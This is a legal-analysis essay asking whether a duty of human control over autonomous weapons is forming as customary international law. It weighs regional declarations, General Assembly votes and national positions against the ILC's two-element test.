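# Is human control over the use of force becoming a rule of customary international law?

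## How customary law forms and what a human control rule would say

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by their operator. Many governments say that humans must keep control over the force such weapons use. In November 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states want a binding agreement. Countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). No treaty exists, and a November 2026 conference in Geneva ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

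Customary international law is unwritten law that arises from a general practice that states accept as law. It binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, except those that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. A customary rule on human control could therefore bind governments that would never join a treaty on it.

It is easy to confuse the claim that a new treaty should require human control with the claims that a customary rule is forming and that existing law already requires control. A government can hold one of these views without the others, but a single sentence in a diplomat's speech can often be read as expressing all three.

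### The two elements of custom

The standard formula comes from Article 38(1)(b) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which refers to "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers read this as two requirements: a general practice, and a belief among states, called opinio juris, that the law requires or permits that practice. The most authoritative guide to both is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The 16 conclusions are not binding, but they follow the approach that states and international courts already took.

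Neither element is enough alone. A widespread practice that nobody regards as obligatory is only a usage, and a belief about the law that no practice supports is "mere aspiration", as the Commission put it. Anyone looking for a rule has to look for each element separately, because proving the practice does not prove the belief. The same document can still be evidence of both. A court judgment, for example, is both an act of the state and a view of what the law is.

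Practice covers what states do and what they say. The Commission noted that lawyers now generally accept words as practice, although some writers have argued that only deeds count. It added that practice sometimes consists only of words, as when governments exchange diplomatic protests. Its list of examples runs from legislation and court decisions to conduct around UN resolutions and the deployment of weapons, and it gave none of these automatic priority. Because words count, a state that owns no autonomous weapons can still help make a rule about them, mainly through what it says.

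Doing nothing can also count as practice, but only if the state holds back deliberately, not because it cannot afford autonomous weapons. Conduct counts only once other states know about it, which is a problem here because armed forces keep much of their software and targeting procedure secret. Campaign groups, companies and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, do not produce practice themselves, but they can provoke states into reacting, and those reactions count.

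The Commission said that practice must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent", but it set no number. Not every state has to take part, though the practice of specially affected states, those most involved in the matter, needs particular attention. Consistency means near uniformity. In the *Fisheries* case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat a ten-mile limit as a general rule because some states had adopted it and others had chosen different limits. Occasional breaches are less damaging, especially where the offending state denies the breach or pleads an exception, because it then acknowledges that the rule exists. No minimum period applies, although the Commission added that there is no such thing as "instant custom".

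Opinio juris requires that states act, or refrain from acting, because they believe the law obliges or entitles them to. To take the Commission's example, governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it. Acting out of policy, convenience or a wish to comply with a treaty that already binds the state does not meet the requirement either. Prohibitions are especially hard to assess on this point because they leave few visible acts, so the argument tends to be about why states held back.

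The evidence can come from public statements, military manuals, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence, court decisions, treaty provisions and conduct around resolutions. The clearest evidence is an express statement that customary law requires or forbids something. A statement that no such rule exists can cancel the effect of practice that otherwise fits the rule. Silence counts only if a state knew of a practice, had time to respond and faced circumstances that called for a response.

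In *State Opinio Juris and International Humanitarian Law Pluralism*, Schmitt and Watts (2015) complained that states had largely stopped giving legal views on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. They argued that only states make this law, and that without regular statements of opinio juris, new custom fails to develop while academics, courts and humanitarian groups fill the gap. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, since governments have discussed them for more than a decade. But it is hard to tell which of the many statements concern the law as it stands (lex lata) and which concern the law a government would like (lex ferenda).

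### The September 2026 definition

A rule must also define the weapons it covers, and for years states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which discusses the question in Geneva, adopted a description by consensus in paragraph 25 of its report. It describes such a weapon as a set of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

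Suppose an operator steers an attack drone by radio towards a stretch of road behind enemy lines. Jamming cuts the link. The drone's software keeps searching the area for anything that resembles a mobile rocket launcher, picks a match and dives into it, killing the crew. No operator intervened in the choice of target, so the drone fits the description. Because the description covers what a weapon can do, the drone arguably fits it even on flights where the link holds and a person makes the decision.

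It is less clear where a weapon system ends. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination" of weapon and components. The Group's chair said the new phrase has the same meaning. Sari doubts it, because parts can operate together even if no one built them for one another. If a separate surveillance aircraft supplied the drone with possible targets, the new phrase might make that aircraft part of the weapon system.

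Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the description is far too broad. It largely follows the US Department of Defense's definition, which they read as already covering anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. They argue that the condition about loss of life does not narrow it much, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. They are writing about definitions, not custom, but their point matters considerably for custom because, if the category includes weapons that states have used for decades, those decades of use are part of the practice.

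Establishing what a weapon did can be just as hard as classifying it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes the case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, but before the report came out it had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Given these conflicting accounts, an outside lawyer cannot say with confidence whether the drone used force without human control or was piloted remotely in the ordinary way.

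### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates the debate, began with Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. From 2013 it published papers arguing for a new rule of international law that would require such control over individual attacks.

Diplomats accepted the idea of human control more readily than calls for an outright ban. It requires no technical knowledge and is vague enough for governments with opposed aims to use. It also let diplomats set aside their dispute over what "autonomy" is and discuss what people must do. In 2019 the parties to the Geneva talks endorsed guiding principles under which humans retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force. Bode traces the idea through texts that give it other names, including "human-machine interaction"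 in the same principles and "human oversight" in a 2023 call to action from a summit in The Hague. She concludes that an explicit commitment to human control has become a "soft legal norm" with a basis in binding law, though its exact substance remains unclear. Soft norms include non-binding political declarations, so her finding does not amount to a claim that human control is customary law.

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard in its defence policy that does not specify a form or degree of control. It has consistently opposed wording such as "meaningful human control" in the Geneva talks, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The September 2026 report refers to control and human judgment together.

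### Geneva and New York

States have discussed this in two UN settings that make decisions very differently. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its parties established the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and the Group's mandate requires it to adopt its report by consensus (GGE on LAWS, 2022). A single state can therefore hold up a text or demand weaker wording in return for its agreement. Campaigners quoted in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* accuse a small group of states of doing this. After the 2026 report, Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought changes "at last minute", according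 to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting.

The General Assembly includes every UN member and can adopt a resolution over the objections of a minority, as it has done on autonomous weapons since 2023. A resolution cannot create custom on its own. The International Law Commission treats it as possible evidence of opinio juris and considers its wording, the size of the majority and the explanations that states give for their votes. Negative votes and abstentions can show that states do not accept the rule.

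Consensus and voting each have a drawback as evidence of custom. Consensus includes the major military powers, but only on language they can all accept. A vote allows stronger language but shows which states reject it.

### Three candidate rules

"Human control is required" could mean at least three different rules, and the drone on the road fares differently under each.

The narrowest new rule would ban weapons that humans cannot control, meaning systems whose effects nobody can adequately predict or limit. It would probably allow the drone if its operators could confine the search to a known area and period and could foresee what the software would attack. Existing law already covers part of this by prohibiting indiscriminate weapons, but it does not ban autonomous weapons as a class. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction, the duty to separate military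 targets from civilians, limits when, where and how armed forces may use these weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

A much more demanding rule would require human control over every attack. Under that rule, the lost radio link could make the strike unlawful, depending on what control means, which states dispute. The strike may be lawful if it is enough that a person chose the area, the type of target and the time limit before launch, but it is unlawful if someone must be able to approve or stop that particular strike. Austria came close to asserting a duty of human control over every attack at the preparatory meeting, when it said that humans "must always remain in control". In the same speech it asked for negotiations on a protocol to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable weapons, so it is uncertain whether Austria was describing existing law or asking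 for a new rule.

The remaining candidate adds nothing to existing law. Commanders must already distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions in attack. On this view, the law requires only the human judgment those duties call for. Turkey read the September 2026 report this way, and a United Nations transcript records its statement that the report's references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond humanitarian law. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important means of ensuring compliance, that states should choose its forms, and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

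A restatement of this kind can still limit what attackers may lawfully do. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the existing duty to verify a target applies to the specific object under attack. Rocket launchers are generally military objectives, but the attacker must still verify that the object the sensor found is a launcher. The drone's strike could be unlawful on that ground alone, without any new rule about control.

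Evidence for one of these rules does not necessarily support another. The Commission insists on comparable instances, and the Permanent Court of International Justice had earlier asked, in the *Lotus* case, for precedents "offering a close analogy". A state's refusal to buy an unpredictable weapon is relevant to the ban, but not to whether an operator must supervise each strike. Turkey's statement supports the restatement and counts against a separate duty of control. A working paper by the ICRC (2026) goes further than any of the three rules by recommending a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly, but the ICRC is not a state and the paper concerns the content of a future treaty.

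A government that believes the law requires control over every attack must also believe that attacking with an uncontrollable weapon is unlawful. But a government can hold the second belief without the first, and most of the language that attracts wide agreement is closer to the second, weaker claim.

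## The case that a rule is forming

Hardly anyone claims outright that customary law already requires human control over weapons. Bode comes close by describing the commitment to human control as a soft legal norm, and Austria came close by saying that humans must always remain in control, but neither asserted a customary rule. Most governments that support human control want a treaty, so anyone who argues that custom is forming has to rely on statements governments made for other purposes.

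There is still a serious case that a rule is forming. Since February 2023, governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have declared jointly that meaningful human control is necessary, and more than 150 states a year have voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Many gave legal reasons. Latin American and Caribbean states wanted human control so that individuals and states would remain accountable, and West African governments called it critical to upholding legal obligations. In 2025 the General Assembly linked the role of humans in the use of force to compliance with international law. A government that thinks it needs human control to obey the law goes further than one that finds such control prudent or humane, and its view is close to opinio juris, the belief that the law requires a practice. The statements can also count as state practice.

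Statements by opponents of a treaty also lend some support to the case that a rule is forming. Russia has called human control an important means of complying with the law, and US policy requires appropriate levels of human judgment. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on the September 2026 text from Geneva. That text mentions both control and judgment. These governments disagree about how much control the law requires and who decides what form it takes, but they do not generally defend weapons that nobody controls. On the most favourable reading, states already agree on a core rule and are arguing about its limits.

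### The regional declarations

Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica on 24 February 2023, according to *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (Moyes, 2023). They declared that "it is paramount to maintain meaningful human control", both to prevent further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure individual accountability and state responsibility. The word "maintain" slightly supports the argument for custom because it implies that control is already normal, but it does not show that the 33 governments thought the law required such control.

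The same governments committed to promoting the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument and wrote that the international community must respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch read those words as an acknowledgement that existing law has limits. That seems the natural reading, although a government can also want to strengthen a rule it believes already exists.

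The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration in Port of Spain on 6 September 2023. Its members resolved to support the "indispensability of meaningful human control" whenever force is used, and by doing so to encourage work towards a treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, 2023). "Indispensability" is the strongest word in any of these declarations, but the rest of the sentence presents a treaty as the way to secure that control. The treaty they sought would ban unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons capable of using force without meaningful human control, ban weapons designed or employed to attack people, and regulate the rest.

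In its press release on the declaration, CARICOM (2023) stated that "no specific international law" yet governs how states develop or use autonomous weapons, so it probably did not believe that a customary rule on human control was already in force. It left room for general rules to apply, however, because it also questioned whether weapons without human control conform to humanitarian law.

Representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, on 17 and 18 April 2024. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024), they expressed concern about deadly force without meaningful human control and called such control "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations". Of all the regional wording, this is the most useful to someone arguing for a customary rule, because it presents control as a condition of meeting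 duties that states already have.

It appears in the preamble, however, among the reasons for concern. The representatives then made four commitments, none of which mentions human control: to support treaty negotiations, strengthen regional cooperation, promote dialogue with outside groups, and work towards "the emergence of a common regional position". The last implies that West African states did not yet have a common position. They also wanted to reinforce existing law by "establishing new legally binding rules".

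The representatives at Freetown recalled two African positions from 2021. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an expert body that does not speak for governments, had drawn attention to the need for meaningful human control. The African Group in Geneva, which represents governments, had called for a new instrument to ensure such control. After the Freetown meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* reported that a majority of African states support negotiating new law. African states have not voted uniformly in the General Assembly, however. Mali opposed the Assembly's first resolution in 2023 but voted for the 2025 text in committee. Burundi abstained on the 2025 text in committee and then voted against it in the plenary.

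Lists of such declarations also include Kampala, which most likely refers to the final document of the Non-Aligned Movement's summit there in January 2024. The Movement is a worldwide group of mostly developing countries. Docherty and Wareham count 125 members and note that it had promoted a binding treaty even before Belén. The Kampala document therefore belongs with the calls for new law. It is also weak evidence of what each member believes. India, for example, is a member but had voted against the General Assembly's resolution a month earlier.

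These declarations involve fewer states than their number suggests, because some states joined more than one. Caribbean governments attended the Belén conference and adopted their own text seven months later. The Belén and Freetown texts together cover at most 48 countries, about a quarter of the UN's membership. Repeated declarations show that these governments are consistent, but evidence of a general practice must come from more states.

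### The votes in New York

The General Assembly is that larger body. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on a draft resolution each autumn, and the plenary usually votes on it in December. The table shows how many states voted for, voted against or abstained in the plenary votes from 2023 to 2025.

| Resolution | Vote | What the Assembly said | US | Russia | India | Israel | China | UK |
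| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78/241 (2023) | 152-4-11 | Asked for states' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force | For | Against | Against | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| 79/62 (2024) | 166-3-15 | Noted calls for a treaty and set up consultations in New York | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| 80/57 (2025) | 164-6-7 | Stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" | Against | Against | For | Against | Abstained | For |

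The totals for the first two resolutions come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and those for the third from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

Support is very broad, but it has not widened. Votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, largely because 17 more states took part. Among those taking part, 91% voted in favour in 2023, 90% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. In committee, votes for the draft resolutions fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

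In October 2026 the committee's latest text on autonomous weapons received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The plenary was adopting other disarmament resolutions by 4 December, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that a Chinese one had passed. It is not clear whether the plenary had voted on the autonomous weapons text by then.

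The totals have remained steady, but some states have changed position substantially. India opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second and supported the third. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in committee a year later, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other state, abstained in 2024 and does not appear in the committee's 2025 voting list. The United States supported the first two resolutions but joined Russia in voting against the third, and Israel moved from abstention to opposition.

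India's change may have more to do with the forum than with growing acceptance of a customary rule. India has generally regarded Geneva as the proper place for this subject. In 2024 the Assembly set up separate consultations in New York, whereas in 2025 it asked the CCW's parties to finish their own text. A government can welcome the 2025 approach without changing its view of the law.

The UN library's record of the 2025 General Assembly resolution makes support look broader than it was by listing Russia and China among the additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, and the record takes the sponsors from the Assembly's 51st meeting although the vote took place at the 52nd. The sponsorship of the 2024 text is clearer. Human Rights Watch says Austria put it forward with 27 co-sponsors.

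### What the Assembly voted for

In the preamble to its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly stressed the importance of the role of humans "to ensure responsibility and accountability and for States to comply with international law". This matters to the argument for custom because it gives a legal reason for involving humans. But the resolution does not use the words "human control", and having a "role" is much less demanding than having control. A commander who sets a search area and a time limit before launch has a role in the use of force, and so does an operator who approves each strike.

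The Assembly used the language of obligation elsewhere in the preamble, where it reaffirmed that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law "must not be used". This statement describes existing law, and 164 states voted for the resolution that contains it. It supports the restatement of existing duties and part of the narrow ban on uncontrollable weapons, but it does not help to establish a separate duty of control over every attack.

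The Assembly's decisions, which are in the numbered paragraphs, concern procedure. The Assembly encouraged further discussion, urged more states to join the CCW, and called on the treaty's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also put the subject on the next year's agenda. A state could support each of these decisions and still believe that no rule on human control exists yet.

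On the same day, the Assembly was much more direct in a resolution on nuclear weapons, which demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over command and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In committee, France and the United Kingdom had supported the autonomous weapons draft but opposed the nuclear one. Russia and the United States also opposed the nuclear draft. Disputes over nuclear disarmament probably explain much of the difference, so it would be wrong to conclude that those states reject human control. Still, a resolution demanding human control over autonomous weapons might also receive fewer than 164 votes.

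Governments use explanations of vote to say what they are and are not accepting, which can change what a vote means. In the 2025 session, on a different subject, Mexico voted for a resolution against being the first to place weapons in outer space but said its support "must not be understood at any time as tacit endorsement" of a right to place them there second, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). An advocate of custom who counts 164 votes as 164 legal opinions has to assume that none of those states had a similar reservation about human control.

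### The two-tier approach

Many supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In Geneva in 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed a version that would outlaw lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Other weapons with autonomous features would remain lawful, provided that humans kept enough control to comply with humanitarian law. By 2025 the idea had spread well beyond Europe, and the General Assembly noted the UN Secretary-General's calls for a treaty with a similar approach.

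The prohibited tier may be the best candidate for a customary rule, because even many governments that dislike the phrase "meaningful human control" could accept a ban on weapons outside all human command. Their acceptance would be only weak evidence of such a rule, though, because armed forces have little use for a weapon that no commander can direct or stop. A state that does without one may be acting out of military prudence rather than a sense of legal obligation.

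Supporters also disagree about which weapons belong in the prohibited tier. CARICOM's members would ban autonomous weapons that target people, while the European proposal applied the ban to weapons outside human command. In the *Fisheries* case, the court rejected the ten-mile limit because of this kind of inconsistency. An advocate of custom can answer that everyone agrees on at least the narrower prohibition, but that answer supports only an equally narrow rule.

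Austria tried to build on this common ground at a conference in Vienna in April 2024, which more than 140 states attended. In a closing summary, the Austrian chair favoured prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and regulating the others. The summary is good evidence of Austria's position, but the participating governments had not negotiated it, and their attendance does not show that they agreed with it.

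Joint statements are better evidence, because governments choose to join them. Seventy states joined one at the First Committee in 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots. In September 2025 Brazil spoke in Geneva for 42 countries that considered the Group of Governmental Experts' draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and a year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Ireland led a further statement by 50 states in October 2026.

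About 160 states will vote for a General Assembly resolution that stresses the role of humans, but only 98 want a binding agreement, and only a little over 70 have accepted the Geneva draft as a basis for negotiating one. Support for a treaty has grown slowly. CARICOM had already put the number of states in favour at more than 90 in September 2023.

### The Secretary-General and the campaigners

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and in July 2023 he urged states to adopt a treaty on them by 2026. He repeated the call that October with ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric. They argued that "setting clear international red lines will benefit all States", as Computer Weekly reported, and they renewed their appeal in August 2026. In November, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported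 that Guterres had asked the CCW's parties in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The parties agreed only to further talks and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Guterres has sometimes sounded as if he were describing an existing obligation. In a 2025 statement to the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots quoted his warning to the Security Council that "humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions". But he does not speak for member states, and his specific proposal is narrower than this warning. As the representatives at Freetown summarised it, he wants to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. If a weapon must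 meet both conditions to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons whose use is already unlawful.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, makes a political case for a treaty. Human Rights Watch accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but points out that armed forces limited their targets, operating time and area of use. It fears that advances in AI will remove those limits and let machines determine where, when and against what to use force. It also warns of an arms race, the spread of such weapons to new users, and a lower threshold for going to war. It reports that most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and to require such control over all others.

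Docherty and Wareham argue that existing law and voluntary promises are inadequate. They say humanitarian law and human rights law "badly need an update" because they were written for humans and not machines. They criticise the non-binding initiatives that the Netherlands and the United States launched in February 2023 for accepting the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law and ethical principles. They also argue that codes of conduct let governments appear to act while avoiding new obligations.

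Campaigners blame the lack of a treaty largely on the CCW's consensus rule. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of using the rule to block negotiations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the September 2026 text.

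Docherty and Wareham propose moving the negotiations to another forum. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN, and they began work on the nuclear weapons ban through a vote in the General Assembly. Docherty and Wareham argue that like-minded states can conclude a strong treaty in 15 months or less by these routes. The major military powers could not veto such a treaty but could decline to join it.

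## The case that no rule exists

Sceptics read much of the same evidence differently. They argue that dozens of governments are most likely asking for a treaty that requires human control because no law requires it yet. They also say that humanitarian law already restrains autonomous weapons well enough, and that the states that build these weapons have never accepted a separate duty of human control.

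### What existing law regulates

Under humanitarian law, the legality of an attack depends mainly on its target, its expected effects and the care the attackers took. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or if it causes unnecessary suffering. None of these rules limits how much of an attack can be left to software. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* accordingly says that the law of war does not specifically prohibit or restrict autonomy in weapons.

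Sceptics can also point to the long use of automatic air and missile defences. In the Secretary-General's 2024 summary of governments' views for the UN General Assembly, several states noted that these systems had operated for decades "without legal controversy". Those states wanted to keep defensive systems out of the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the same history counts against a general duty to control every attack. A person typically switches a missile defence on and supervises it, while software picks out incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot. The precedent is much weaker for a drone that searches a wide area for vehicles to attack, because civilians may be there.

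A duty of human control might make war worse for civilians. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that autonomous weapons could pose less risk to civilians than conventional weapons do, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. If that were true of a particular weapon, the duty to take precautions might favour leaving the final choice to software. Whether it is true depends on how the weapon performs in combat, and armed forces publish little about that.

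Supporters of a control rule answer that the duties of humanitarian law bind people, so someone must know enough about the weapon and the target to fulfil those duties. Most sceptics accept this. They dispute whether a strike that hits a lawful target, harms no civilians and follows every precaution can still be unlawful because no person controlled it. The Secretary-General's summary includes the view, without naming the states behind it, that a focus on meaningful human control "was not useful" and that no single standard would be appropriate.

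### The United States

The US position rests on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, so a commander's choices before launch could satisfy the directive.

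The directive determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials. It does not ban any, though Lawfare notes that many people, including some inside the department, think it does. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported, and a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Other states therefore cannot see how the department applies its standard, which limits the value of these reviews as state practice.

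Officials do not always describe the policy the same way. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an officer who said that policy required a human in the decision cycle. The official's account better supports the argument for a customary rule, but the official was describing departmental policy and did not say that international law requires an operator in the loop.

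The policy may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September, when the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons themselves. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

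Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, defining controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when needed. But it presents this as a policy for adopting AI faster, and does not say that international law requires it. Three administrations have written or ordered changes to this directive, which suggests that the United States considers itself free to set the standard, although a government can reword a policy while believing that the law sets a minimum.

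Changing the definitions could matter as much as changing the standard. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a limited update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the directive treat the software that chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone or missile that delivers the force. Under that definition, far more of what armed forces already do would count as practice with autonomous weapons.

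Internationally, the United States has offered voluntary standards instead of a treaty. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023, asks states to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, review new weapons for legality and train the people who use them. More than 50 states have endorsed it. The State Department describes it as non-binding guidelines, so an endorsement is good evidence that a government thinks these measures are sensible, but not that it thinks the law requires them.

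By early 2026 the United States was unwilling to join even some voluntary texts. It and China declined to sign a declaration of 20 principles at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. One principle affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they saw the need for restrictions but did not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not. A state that declines to sign for that reason is making a strategic choice, so its refusal is little evidence for or against a legal rule.

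The Pentagon's spokesperson told Reuters, when discussing a treaty, "We have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient". Sceptics can fairly quote this as a rejection of new rules, but it does not expressly deny a customary duty. Someone who believed that existing law already required human control could also find it sufficient.

### Russia, India and Israel

KSL reported that Amnesty International groups Russia, India, the United States and China as states that prefer national guidelines or existing law. Israel also opposes a treaty. These governments' reasons differ, and some are better evidence against a customary rule than others.

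Russia accepts that human control matters, but it has argued in Geneva that phrases such as "meaningful human control" have no legal content and only politicise the discussion. It also says that direct control by an operator is not the only option. Of the major military powers, Russia has come closest to saying outright that no common legal standard exists.

India's objections are mostly about timing and forum. It has called a binding treaty premature and wants the subject to stay in the CCW. It has also warned against stigmatising technology that has civilian uses and against widening the technological gap between countries. A government that finds a treaty premature probably does not think the rule already exists, but India has said much less than Russia about what the law now requires.

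Israel has argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and so help armed forces comply with humanitarian law, which it considers adequate. It says human judgment will always be part of the use of autonomous weapons, but it resists "human control" as a separate standard. Its position is close to that of the United States and allows commanders to exercise their judgment before launch.

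The United States, India and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in most detail. When they say existing law is enough, they rely largely on the customary versions of those rules. They therefore cannot easily object to being bound by custom in general, and have to argue instead that states have not accepted a rule requiring human control.

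### China and the United Kingdom

China has said it would support a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In papers submitted in Geneva in 2018 and 2022, it listed five basic characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. They are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, and cannot be stopped once started. They also kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets, and learn from their surroundings so that their abilities grow beyond what people expected.

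Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and one that kills indiscriminately is already unlawful. The ban would not cover the drone that loses its radio link and searches a road for rocket launchers, because it attacks a specified type of target and does not learn new functions on its own.

China's description of "acceptable" weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The jammed drone does not meet this description either, since nobody can recall it. It is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable in China's terms, and China has not explained how the law applies to weapons in between. An advocate of a customary rule can cite the description of acceptable weapons, while a sceptic can cite the description of unacceptable ones.

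Britain comes closer to accepting human control by name. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British defence ministry's commitment to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and a 2024 ministry rulebook that calls for "appropriate human oversight". Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. But the phrase "context-appropriate" gives commanders much the same flexibility as the US standard, and all of this is national policy.

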